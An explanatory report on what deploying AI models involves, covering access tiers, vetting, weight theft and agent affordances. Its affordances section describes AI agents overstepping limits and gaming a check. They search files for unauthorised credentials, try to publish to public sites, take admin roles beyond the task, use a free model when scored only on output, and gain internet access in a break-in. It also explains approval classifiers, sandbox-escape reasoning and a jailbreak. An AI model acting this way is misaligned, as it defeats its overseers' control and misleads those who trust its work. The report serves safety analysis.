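# AI Deployment as Access, Affordances, Persistence and Scale

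## What counts as deploying a model

Deployment means putting a trained AI model to use, whether the user is the public, a paying customer or the company that built the model. Four things about a model in use can change separately: who can reach it, what tools and permissions it has, what carries over from one run to the next, and how many copies run. In everyday speech, "deployment" usually means the day a company opens a model to everyone, but a public launch need not change all four.

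How deployed a model is depends on whether we go by public launch or by what the model can do without further human help. One company's chatbot might talk to millions of people but only return text, so it cannot open a web page, save a file or send a message. Another company might keep its newest model secret but let forty of its engineers run it with administrator rights, so that it can rewrite code, start jobs on the company's computers and delete data. Only the chatbot counts as deployed by the first measure, but the internal model is more deployed by the second.

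Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that the company came to use the model "quite broadly" during early internal use, often with "greater affordances" (more means of acting on the world) and less human interaction than earlier models had. It also reports rare cases in which the model took reckless, excessive measures to finish a difficult task.

### Models, systems and agents

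A model is a program that turns inputs, such as a question, into outputs, such as an answer. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the units of a neural network affect one another. Training adjusts the weights using a vast number of examples. The first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Inference is running the trained model on a new input, which costs far less. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) repeats an estimate of $40 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4, compared with a few cents for answering a single query.

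A model's finished weights are a set of files that do nothing until someone loads them onto chips. Many instances of the model can then run at once. An instance is one running copy with its own context, which is the text and other material it is given. Two people chatting with the same product at the same moment use two instances of one model.

Most people use a system rather than a bare model. A system is one or more models plus everything the developer has built around them. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that adds a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. These additions affect risk. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, written by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at the evaluation organization Apollo Research, describes a model that has no skill at attacking computer networks until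 its standing instructions include the documentation for hacking software. The system in use is then different and more dangerous, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

An agent is an instance set up to pursue a goal over many steps, using tools. A coding agent, for example, reads a program, edits it, runs the tests and tries again when they fail, with little or no human attention.

Safeguards limit what a system does. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, monitor use, and require a person to approve some actions. The same model may run under different safeguards in different places. Stix and colleagues point out that developers experiment in-house with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones, and are never released to the public. They also suspect that companies feel some pressure to loosen internal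 safeguards, since safeguards often reduce capability. This was an inference, and in April 2025 they could find no public evidence about which tools and permissions internal systems had.

### Deployment and release

Software engineers had already separated deployment from release. *Continuous Delivery vs Continuous Deployment* (2010), a post by a co-author of the book *Continuous Delivery*, states that "deployment does not imply release". A team can install each new version in a test environment without any customer seeing it. *Decoupling deployment from release* (2015), from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends reserving "deployment" for a change to a program's components or infrastructure, and "release" for the moment a change reaches end users. New code can then be deployed to live servers but stay switched off or hidden until managers choose to release it.

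The same distinction applies to AI models. Deployment is a state that comes in degrees, while release is the event that gives people outside the developer access to the model. A company can deploy a model without releasing it by using it only internally, even for years. It can also release a model without deploying it, by publishing the weights and running no copies itself, in which case the people who download the model deploy it.

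Usage in the field varies. Bengio and colleagues count internal use as deployment and define release as making a model available to others. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, in their 2022 proposal *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, instead make release the broader term and treat putting a model into a product as one form of it. Even a single company can count internal use as deployment in one statement and not in another. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, quotes Anthropic as writing that it had "deployed several snapshots" of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional internal use, but that it had used versions of Claude Opus 4.7 "substantially internally before deploying it".

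Internal deployment means use only within the organization that developed the model. Pistillo notes that it can come before release or be the only deployment a model ever has. It can range from help with small tasks in a legal department to running large parts of the company's research. The most cited example is GPT-4, which Stix and colleagues describe as available inside OpenAI for six months before release. OpenAI said it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration, which may have involved much less everyday use than "internal deployment" suggests, so the Opus cases are better evidence.

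Some researchers expect the internal stage to lengthen. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), ten of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and four expected public deployment. These are forecasts from a small group, but one participant described how this could happen. A company would train a large model, keep it internal, and sell cheaper models trained on its outputs. The public would then see a release, but not the company's most capable model.

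### The product picture and GPT-2

Equating deployment with public launch makes sense for ordinary products. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by the evaluation nonprofit METR, compares AI companies' safety policies with the testing of cars, toys and medical devices. Manufacturers run crash tests and choking tests before selling a product because the main danger is to consumers, who aren't exposed to it until it goes on sale.

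METR grants that this picture fits AI when harm comes from malicious customers or mass adoption. The picture fails when possessing a model, or using it in-house, endangers outsiders. Thieves might steal the weights, employees might misuse the model, or agents working inside the company might pursue goals that nobody intended. METR prefers to compare AI to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society demands strong security long before anyone uses them. In early 2025 METR was arguing from the nature of the technology and cited no incident of harm from possession or internal use.

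The idea that deploying a model means releasing a product first became hard to apply in 2019, with OpenAI's language model GPT-2. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced a model with 1.5 billion parameters (numbers set during training, mostly weights) that could write coherent paragraphs, but the company declined to publish it for fear of fake news, impersonation and automated spam. It published a much smaller version instead and called the decision an experiment. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the choice as unusual in a community that normally shares its trained models, and the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some people in the field saw the decision as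 a smart precaution and others as a publicity stunt.

OpenAI then carried out what it called a staged release, publishing a family of models gradually and allowing time after each stage to study the effects. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), it released the 124-million-parameter model in February, the 355-million model in May, the 774-million model in August, and the full 1.5-billion model after nine months. From May, OpenAI shared the two largest versions with outside partners before releasing them publicly. Some partners signed a legal agreement and received the model, while others drew samples from it through a secure interface. OpenAI also published a large set of texts from all four sizes to help others work on detecting machine-written prose.

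Solaiman and colleagues found minimal evidence that GPT-2 had been misused. People on public forums had discussed misusing it, mostly with little technical understanding, but the researchers saw no one building the tools to do so. They acknowledged that state-backed groups would be much harder to observe. The finding also doesn't show whether the delay prevented harm or GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The delay applied only to OpenAI, and students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version, partly to show that they could. A leak can end a staged release more abruptly. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, and that the weights leaked 12 days later.

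The release of GPT-2 expanded the idea of deployment only by making access a matter of degree, from staff to partners to everyone. OpenAI still treated the model as a product whose danger began when outsiders got hold of it. This was sensible enough for a model that could only write text.

Developers had kept models from the public before Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Liang and colleagues noted in 2022 that Google and DeepMind had released only papers about their largest models, PaLM and Gopher. The blogger thezvi therefore overstated the case in *Claude Mythos* by calling Mythos Preview the first model other than GPT-2 that its maker initially withheld from public use altogether. Even the smallest GPT-2 was public from the first day. OpenAI worried about what strangers would write with GPT-2. Anthropic also worried about strangers, because Mythos Preview was so good at finding ways to break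 into software, but it had to consider what the model might do on Anthropic's own machines too. The Institute for Security and Technology noted in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) before broader internal use as an agent. The most concerning behavior emerged only after that review, in monitored internal use. Treating deployment as the release of a product leaves out this kind of review, which takes place before wider use inside the company.

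### What the line between training and deployment tracks

Sharkey and colleagues think the distinction between training and deployment matters for risk only because it reflects, "albeit imperfectly", the affordances available to a system. They use "affordances" to mean the resources and opportunities in the system's environment for influencing the world.

Their reasoning starts from the fact that a system affects the world only through what it does, which depends on what it has learned and on what its surroundings allow. They derive three kinds of capability from this distinction. A model in cold storage, saved on a disk and not loaded, keeps everything it learned but can't do any of it. Once the model is loaded and connected to users and networks, it can do much more, although its weights haven't changed. Risk therefore tends to rise when deployment starts, because of the new connections.

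The tendency has exceptions. A model that learns online, updating its weights while it browses the web, has a live connection before its training ends. Sharkey and colleagues also warn against giving a system root access, meaning unrestricted control, to a supercomputing cluster during training. In later practice, training and deployment have also overlapped. Snapshots of Opus 4.6 went into internal use while the model was still in late-stage training.

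The claim's meaning depends on how broadly "affordances" is defined, and Sharkey and colleagues define it very broadly. They list "extent of system distribution" as one determinant of affordances, and it covers the number of people a system interacts with, the open publication of its weights and even the theft of those weights. Under that definition the claim is hard to deny, partly because the definition excludes so little. If affordances are only tools and permissions, the claim is false, because the chatbot from the opening gains no tools on launch day, but millions of people can then act on its answers, some of them with bad intentions.

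METR raises the separate difficulty that a model's weights can be stolen once they exist. A company can end the risks of using a model by withdrawing it from the market or stopping internal use, but stopping training doesn't remove the risk of theft. The end of training therefore matters even for a model in cold storage, unless one counts a future thief's computers among the model's present affordances, which seems a stretch. Either way, a practical rule from Sharkey and colleagues still applies. They recommend auditing any decision that expands a system's affordances, whatever the current phase of development is called.

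### Four dimensions

Deployment, in the broad sense, has four parts. Access is who can reach a model and how deeply, whether through prompts, settings, fine-tuning (further training on new data) or the weights. Affordances, in the narrower sense, are the resources and opportunities a system has for acting on the world, such as tools, credentials and network connections. Persistence is how much state survives from one run to the next, for instance in saved notes or files. Scale is how many copies run and how much work they do together.

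Safeguards can act on access, affordances, persistence or scale. For example, an identity check narrows access, and an approval step limits what an agent does with its tools.

More people can access the chatbot from the opening, and it almost certainly runs at a larger scale. But the internal model has more affordances and, if it works on files that outlast each session, more persistence, so neither is simply "more deployed" than the other. The table compares both with weights in cold storage and a downloadable model, giving typical values for each. Most entries for the downloadable model are left open because they depend on whoever downloads it.

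| Case | Access | Affordances | Persistence | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in cold storage | Staff who control the storage, or a thief | None until someone loads the weights | The weights last, but no run leaves anything behind | No copies running |
| Public chatbot without tools | Anyone with an account, through prompts | Text replies only | Little beyond the conversation, unless the developer adds memory | Very many short conversations at once |
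| Internal coding agent | Employees, sometimes with looser safeguards | Code, credentials, company computers | Edited code, files and notes | A few copies, or as many as the company's chips allow |
| Downloadable model | Anyone, down to the weights | Whatever each operator connects | Whatever each operator stores | Unknown to the developer |

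## Access: who can reach a model

Access to a model varies in breadth, which is how many people can reach it and how carefully the developer has vetted them, and in depth, which is what those people can do with it. People with the shallowest access type prompts and read answers. Customers who connect their own software through an API (application programming interface) can usually also write the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any user's message. Fine-tuning is a deeper form of access because it changes the model's weights. People who have a copy of the weights can do all of this on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor them or cut them off.

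Safeguards tend to weaken as access deepens. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that fine-tuning can override a model's safety training even when the developer keeps the weights, and even when the customer means no harm. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access for outside evaluators who test models before release. Black-box access lets evaluators send queries and see outputs. Grey-box access also shows them some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigned to each possible next word. White-box access adds the rest of the internals and the ability to fine-tune. Even grey-box access can expose trade secrets, because those probabilities can let an evaluator work out the model's size and parts of its design.

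### The release gradient

The best-known scale of access comes from Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman sorted systems announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels by how their developers first released them.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with samples the developer picked | DeepMind's Gopher, Google's Imagen |
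| Gradual or staged | Successive versions over a period of months | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | An interface to a model on the developer's servers | Midjourney's image generator |
| Cloud or API | Queries from their own software, sometimes fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every component behind them | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM, GPT-J |

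The levels of access run mostly from shallow to deep. Staged release doesn't fit this order well because it describes a timetable. GPT-2 was released in stages, for example, but people could download each version as it came out. Developers choose separately how widely to offer access, and can limit any level between the two extremes to selected people or open it to the public. A hosted model might serve a hundred approved researchers or anyone with a browser.

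Gated access is easier to enforce for hosted models than for downloadable ones. A company can revoke an account on its servers, but it can't stop someone who has downloaded the weights from passing them to a colleague. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman also lists screen-sharing and borrowed passwords among the ways around a gate, but still considers gating worthwhile because it creates some barrier.

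### Available but out of reach

The gradient covers what a developer makes available, which is a poor guide to who can use it. *Beyond Release*, by Solaiman and colleagues, breaks access into three axes. Resourcing is whether people can afford to run the system. Technical usability is whether they have the interface, skills and legal permission to operate it. Utility is whether the system is useful to them, for example in their language.

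Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest open-weight models of early 2025, but few university departments had the resources to run it on their own hardware. Its 405 billion parameters take up 2 bytes each at their original precision, so the weights fill 810 gigabytes of memory. An Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centers, has 80 gigabytes of memory and cost about $25,000 at the time. Loading the weights takes 11 of these chips. Processing the longest inputs the model accepts takes another 123 gigabytes, which raises the total to 12 chips, or $300,000 before servers and electricity. Storing the parameters at lower precision cuts the cost of the chips to about $200,000.

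Millions of people used GPT-4, although OpenAI never published its weights. OpenAI paid for the chips and put a chat window in front of the model, so users needed neither hardware nor technical skill. Cheap hosting can do the same for an open-weight model. According to Solaiman and colleagues, running DeepSeek's v3 model privately took $256,000 worth of chips, while DeepSeek charged outsiders at most 27 cents to process a million tokens (word fragments) of input. Small models trained on the outputs of larger ones make access easier still, and some can run on a personal computer.

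An interface can also widen access for people with bad intentions. Skilled users had access to image generators before developers built them into simple apps for making fake nude pictures. *Beyond Release* notes that minors have both used these apps and been targeted with them. The high cost of running a model deters some attackers as well as many researchers, but a well-funded attacker can pay it and run an open-weight model that no company monitors. Open-weight models that are expensive to run may therefore exclude ordinary academics more reliably than they exclude government hackers.

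Utility is the least developed of the three axes. Solaiman and colleagues include under it the languages a model supports, its context length (how much text it can take in at once) and the date its training data ends. Llama's documentation listed eight languages, while DeepSeek's listed dozens. Supporting a new language opens the model to both honest users and attackers, often in places where the developer has few people who can monitor what they write.

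### Tiered access

A developer that hosts a model can give different people different access to it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on one underlying model. Any subscriber can use Fable, but organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos.

Fable and Mythos differ in their safeguards. Fable comes with classifiers, separate programs that look for dangerous requests. According to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), they block most biology research tasks and high-risk security work such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). When a classifier blocks a request, an older model answers it instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. On other tasks, the two products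 should perform almost identically. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a benchmark of scientific research tasks.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, reports that these partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, and each organization had to meet its security requirements. The company wrote that it wanted to offer such capabilities to everyone, but that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had strong enough safeguards to do so.

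One week later Anthropic released Fable 5, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described as its first model of this class for the general public. The US government soon used export controls to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its safeguards. When the models returned, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The jailbreak suggests that Anthropic's caution on June 2 was justified. The suspension was possible because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled, and would have been impossible if the public had already downloaded the weights.

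In October Anthropic expanded its scheme for security professionals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, each with looser safeguards than the last.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Users per organization | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
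| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, writing attack code | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

The checks get stricter with each tier. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company that wants Red Team Access must confirm that it runs background checks and provide evidence of its security work, such as accreditation or professional certificates. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Some uses, including extortion and election interference, are prohibited at every tier.

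Many of the rules are meant to keep access from spreading after approval. Members may use the program only on their own organization's systems unless Anthropic separately approves work for clients. Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that would let those clients prompt the model themselves. Defense Access customers must replace their API keys, the secret codes that identify their software, at least every seven days. If an organization on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its user limit, either 75 or 25, all of its workspaces lose the special access until it is back under the limit.

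Pogorelec reports that business customers can also use Mythos without joining the program, through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws. They can use the model only for this purpose, which is probably shallower access than being free to write any prompt.

OpenAI runs a similar program. It began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, and later added more tiers. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the checks on individuals include government ID. Individuals must also sign in with a physical security key, so a stolen password isn't enough to use their account. The tiers are now called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Sol refuses fewer security requests from approved Blue users, but the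 stronger GPT-6 Astra does so only for Red users. A specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval and accepts requests only from internet addresses on an agreed list. OpenAI also gave an earlier model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to the US and UK governments' AI institutes for outside testing of its capabilities and safeguards.

Such checks can fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, which it called its own error. It withdrew access from the affected Blue accounts and asked their owners to reapply. Some owners may have been using looser safeguards without having been properly checked.

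### When breadth matters

If 1 in 100,000 unvetted users were malicious (an illustrative figure), a group of 1,000 would have about a 1% chance of including even one attacker. A group of 100 million would include 1,000 attackers on average.

Suppose vetting turns away 99% of malicious applicants. The hundred million users then include 10 attackers instead of 1,000. For harms that add up, such as fraud or spam, this prevents most of the damage, provided the remaining attackers don't each do much more harm.

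Vetting that stops 99% of malicious applicants can still leave almost all of the risk of a harm that a single attacker could cause, such as releasing a dangerous pathogen. That risk depends on the chance that at least one attacker gets in. If each of *N* users is malicious with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With no vetting and *p* at 1 in 100,000, it passes 50% at about 69,000 users and 95% at about 300,000. Among a hundred million users, 99% effective vetting would cut the expected number of attackers from 1,000 to 10, but the chance that at least one gets in would still be above 99.99%. Reducing it to 1% would require vetting that stops 99.999% of malicious applicants, which no identity check is likely to manage.

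These thresholds are low compared with the access that defenders may need. Anthropic expects that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" will need the most advanced cyber tools. If there were 300,000 of them, and they were as honest as the users in the example, three would be malicious before vetting. Many would be organizations with several users each.

The people who apply may also be less honest than average, because a program offering help with attack code appeals to criminals as well as professionals. If 1 applicant in 100 were malicious and vetting caught 90% of them, it would let through an average of one attacker per 1,000 applications. If 1 in 100,000 ordinary users were malicious, that would be a hundred times as many attackers as in 1,000 ordinary users with no vetting. So a small, vetted group isn't automatically safer than a random group of the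 same size. Its safety depends on who applies, how good the checks are, and what the successful applicants can then do.

Classifiers help because they can stop an attacker who already has an account. But even if a trick gets past a classifier only 1% of the time, someone who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can ban an account after a few suspicious ones. The 99% figure for Fable 5's new classifier applies to one known jailbreak, so we can't infer from it how the classifier would do against a new one.

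### Access that nobody granted

A count of approved users leaves out people who take access without approval. The mildest case is a stolen API key, which gives the thief the same depth of access as its owner until someone notices and cancels it. Both companies attach many rules about keys and passwords to their vetted programs because verifying a penetration tester's identity does little good if criminals can log in as that tester.

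Theft of the weights is much more serious. The thief goes from no access to the deepest level in one step, bypassing the identity checks and classifiers, which run on the developer's servers. Access may begin with one person, but the thief can copy, sell or publish the files. A company that never intended to publish its weights has more to lose than Stability AI did when the Stable Diffusion weights leaked in 2022, because Stability AI had meant to publish them.

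A thief also needs the resources to run a stolen model. For one the size of Llama 3.1 405B, that means hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips, or a way to rent them without attracting attention. The model's 810 gigabytes would take 18 hours to copy at 100 megabits per second, the speed of a fast home connection, so a company that monitors its outgoing traffic would have some chance of catching the theft. Neither obstacle would stop a patient, state-backed group with its own data centers.

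Giving outsiders deeper access to a model makes theft easier. Charnock and colleagues list weight theft and tampering among the risks of giving evaluators white-box access, though they think companies can probably manage these risks. They recommend structured access, in which evaluators run their analyses through a controlled interface and never hold the weights, along with ordinary security practices such as accounts that expire automatically and logs of who opened which file.

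### Misuse by insiders

Narrow access also concentrates power in the people who have it. A company's own staff may be few, but they can often use a model with fewer safeguards than any customer gets, including helpful-only versions. Charnock and colleagues describe an extreme hypothetical case in which a malicious evaluator uses a helpful-only version to carry out a cyberattack.

The earlier arithmetic understates this danger because it includes only the number of attackers, not the harm each could do. If employees were malicious at the same rate as the public, a staff of a thousand would include 0.01 attackers on average, compared with 1,000 in a public of a hundred million. But one employee with an unrestricted model could do more damage than many customers whose requests pass through classifiers. The expected harm from the staff would equal that from the public if a malicious employee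 could do 100,000 times as much harm as the average malicious customer. That seems far-fetched for spam, but not for a catastrophe that the public safeguards reliably prevent, because the expected harm from customers would then be close to zero.

Background checks help only a little, because a trusted employee can change sides or be threatened after passing them. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving each evaluator only the access the job requires and splitting sensitive duties so that nobody can act alone. The same measures would make sense for employees. Anthropic's limits of 75 and 25 users are a similar measure for its customers, who also have insiders.

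### What restriction costs

Restrictions also block people with good reasons for asking. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the company's generally available models "block most cyber work", because the skills that help a security team find a flaw also help an attacker exploit it. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, although Anthropic considers the newer model's safeguards just as robust. If that is right and the requests were similar, more than half of those that Fable 5.1 blocked did not need to be blocked.

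Hugging Face ran into this problem in July 2026 while investigating a break-in by AI agents that later turned out to be OpenAI's (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #78*, 2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its analysts wanted AI to help them reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models through APIs, which meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

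The analysts then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. They finished in hours an analysis that usually takes days, and no stolen passwords or attack data had to leave the company. Hugging Face now advises defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. It added that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Vetted access might have solved the problem. Anthropic's Defense Access tier, introduced three months later, covers incident response and malware analysis. But a decision takes about two days, which is a long time during a break-in, so a company would have to apply in advance. Restrictions may hurt small organizations most, because they are the least likely to think of applying early, to have a security team that could get approved, or to own the hardware to run an open-weight model, which was Hugging Face's alternative.

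Selective access also gives AI companies influence over who can defend themselves well. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that security firms now compete on access to models as well as on talent, data and infrastructure. A firm that fails a review, or is based in a region an access program doesn't serve, may lose work to a rival with access. Solaiman and colleagues write that choosing people by their expertise can also leave out those who would have contributed in ways nobody foresaw.

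Shallow access also weakens safety testing. Evaluators who can only send prompts may miss a dangerous capability that they would find by fine-tuning the model or inspecting its internals. They often have little time, too. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer that limits evaluators' access protects its weights better, but it may then release the model to millions of people after tests that missed a dangerous capability.

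## Affordances: what tools and permissions a model holds

Two engineers at the same company can have identical access to a model but give it very different affordances. One types a question into a chat window and reads the answer. The other runs the model as an agent on a work laptop, where it can open files, run programs and use any passwords stored there. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that a model of modest ability can become a powerful agent once developers connect it to tools, memory and outside resources, and that the capability then lies in the surrounding software as much as in the model.

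### Three kinds of capability

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three sets of possible behaviors, each contained in the next. Contextual capabilities are what a system can do with its current affordances. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with further affordances it can obtain from its current position. Absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances, including ones it cannot obtain.

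Suppose a company runs a coding agent in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the company's network. The agent has a folder of code and a shell, a program that carries out typed commands. It has no internet connection, but it can reach one service shared with the company's other users, a package server that downloads published software from the internet and provides copies on request.

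The agent's contextual capabilities include editing the code, running it and installing packages, but not sending an email. Suppose the package server has a flaw that lets users send any traffic through its internet connection. If the agent is skilled enough to find and exploit the flaw, sending an email is one of its reachable capabilities, even though nobody gave it permission to go online. It might also gain this capability by asking an engineer for internet access. If the model has learned to steer a drone, that is an absolute capability, even if it has no way to access a drone. The email example is realistic, since the agents behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face also gained internet access that nobody had intended them to have.

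"Reachable" can be defined more precisely by building up the agent's affordances in rounds. F₀ is the set of affordances the agent has now. F₁ adds every affordance the agent could obtain by using F₀, F₂ adds every affordance it could obtain by using F₁, and so on until a round adds nothing new. Contextual capabilities are what the agent can do with F₀, and reachable capabilities are what it can do with the final set. In the example, F₀ contains the package server, F₁ adds the server's internet connection, and F₂ might add an email account that the agent opens online.

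The three sets can change independently of one another, as four possible changes to the example show.

| Change | Contextual | Reachable | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer grants the agent internet access | Grows | Hardly changes, if the agent could already get online through the flaw | No change |
| Administrators repair the package server | No change | Shrinks | No change |
| Someone leaves an administrator's password in a file the agent can read | Hardly changes | Grows | No change |
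| The company installs a more capable model with the same permissions | Grows | Grows, perhaps much more | Grows |

Only the engineer's grant would appear in a list of the agent's permissions, because such a list describes F₀. The danger depends on the final set, which also reflects flaws in other systems, forgotten passwords, colleagues' willingness to help and the model's skill. A rule that required an audit only when permissions changed would not require one for the new model.

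In a more extreme case from Sharkey and colleagues, a dangerous system's only connection to the outside world is a single terminal through which researchers talk to it. Its contextual capabilities are tiny. But if it is persuasive enough, it might manipulate the researchers into giving it internet access, so its reachable capabilities could be dangerously large.

The reachable set is hard to measure because nobody can list undiscovered flaws or predict every decision a tired engineer might make. Testers can let an agent try to escape, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that escape is impossible. Sharkey and colleagues similarly argue that watching a system's behavior can show that it has an absolute capability, but can't conclusively show that it lacks one.

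The boundary between contextual and reachable capabilities is also blurry. In one of the paper's examples, a model can't add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, where it could find a calculator. The paper counts addition as reachable, although the model needs no new permission to do it. The classification depends on how many steps the model can take and still count as able to add "right now".

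Another limit is that the sets include everything a system could do, however unlikely. An agent that would get through the package server once in a thousand attempts has internet access in its reachable set, just like one that would succeed every time. Granting the agent internet access therefore matters more than the table suggests, because the agent then has access it might otherwise have failed to get. Sharkey and colleagues use a separate term, propensities, for what a system tends to do with its capabilities.

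The broad definition of affordances also includes how widely a model is distributed. Treating distribution as part of access separates the risk that too many people could misuse the model from the risk that a single agent has too much power, which needs a different remedy.

### Tools, credentials, networks, approvals and money

A language model can only produce text. To read a file, it writes a request in a set format, and ordinary software around the model carries out the request or refuses it. Developers can therefore enforce limits in that software without relying on the model to follow them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how several layers of such limits work in Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

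The list of tools is the simplest layer. Claude Code can use tools that don't change anything, such as file searches, without asking. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because programmers track every change there and can review or undo it. Shell commands, web requests and work outside the folder go through a further check. The length of a tool list is a poor measure of its power, since a shell is a single entry that can start almost any program on the machine.

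Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, determine what other computers will let an agent do. They often belong to the person who started the agent, so other computers treat the agent as that person. Agents also come across credentials that nobody meant them to use. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching settings files for other access keys. A key it found might well have worked, but the user had never agreed to its use.

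Network rules determine which machines an agent can contact. Cutting the connection completely is safest but prevents much useful work, and rules based only on addresses can be too crude. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Blocking such sites isn't practical because programmers use them all day. Claude Code now checks whether the destination is public or private before sending code there.

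Approval steps require a person or an automated system to review an action before the agent takes it. Sharkey and colleagues suggest requiring human permission before an agent goes online, spends money, runs code or creates new instances. In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewer is a classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action it should block. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

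Spending limits cap the money or computing power an agent can use. OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026) describes a platform that lets agents trade from customers' accounts at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The platform has no built-in limit on losses, so customers have to set their own by giving the agent a separate subaccount. Someone who puts $500 in it can lose at most about $500 if the agent can't borrow or transfer in more money.

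A limit in one layer may fail because another layer offers a way around it. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a podcast episode, recounts a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, through an account whose password it had. The account had run out of credit. The agent noted that the test scored only its output, so it searched online for a free model and used that instead. The empty account worked as a spending limit only while the agent had no other source of models, and its internet access gave it many.

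### Least privilege and approval fatigue

Security engineers have long recommended least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the permissions its task requires. One of Anthropic's agents was assigned to set up read-only access to billing records, but it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. A classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the action.

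Least privilege is hard to apply to agents because nobody knows in advance exactly what a task will require. An agent fixing a bug may need to install a package, start a database or read a file in another folder. If its permissions are too narrow, it keeps stopping, and someone has to change the settings each time. Many users give up and write a broad rule. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. It reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program the agent writes, so allowing Python allows nearly everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

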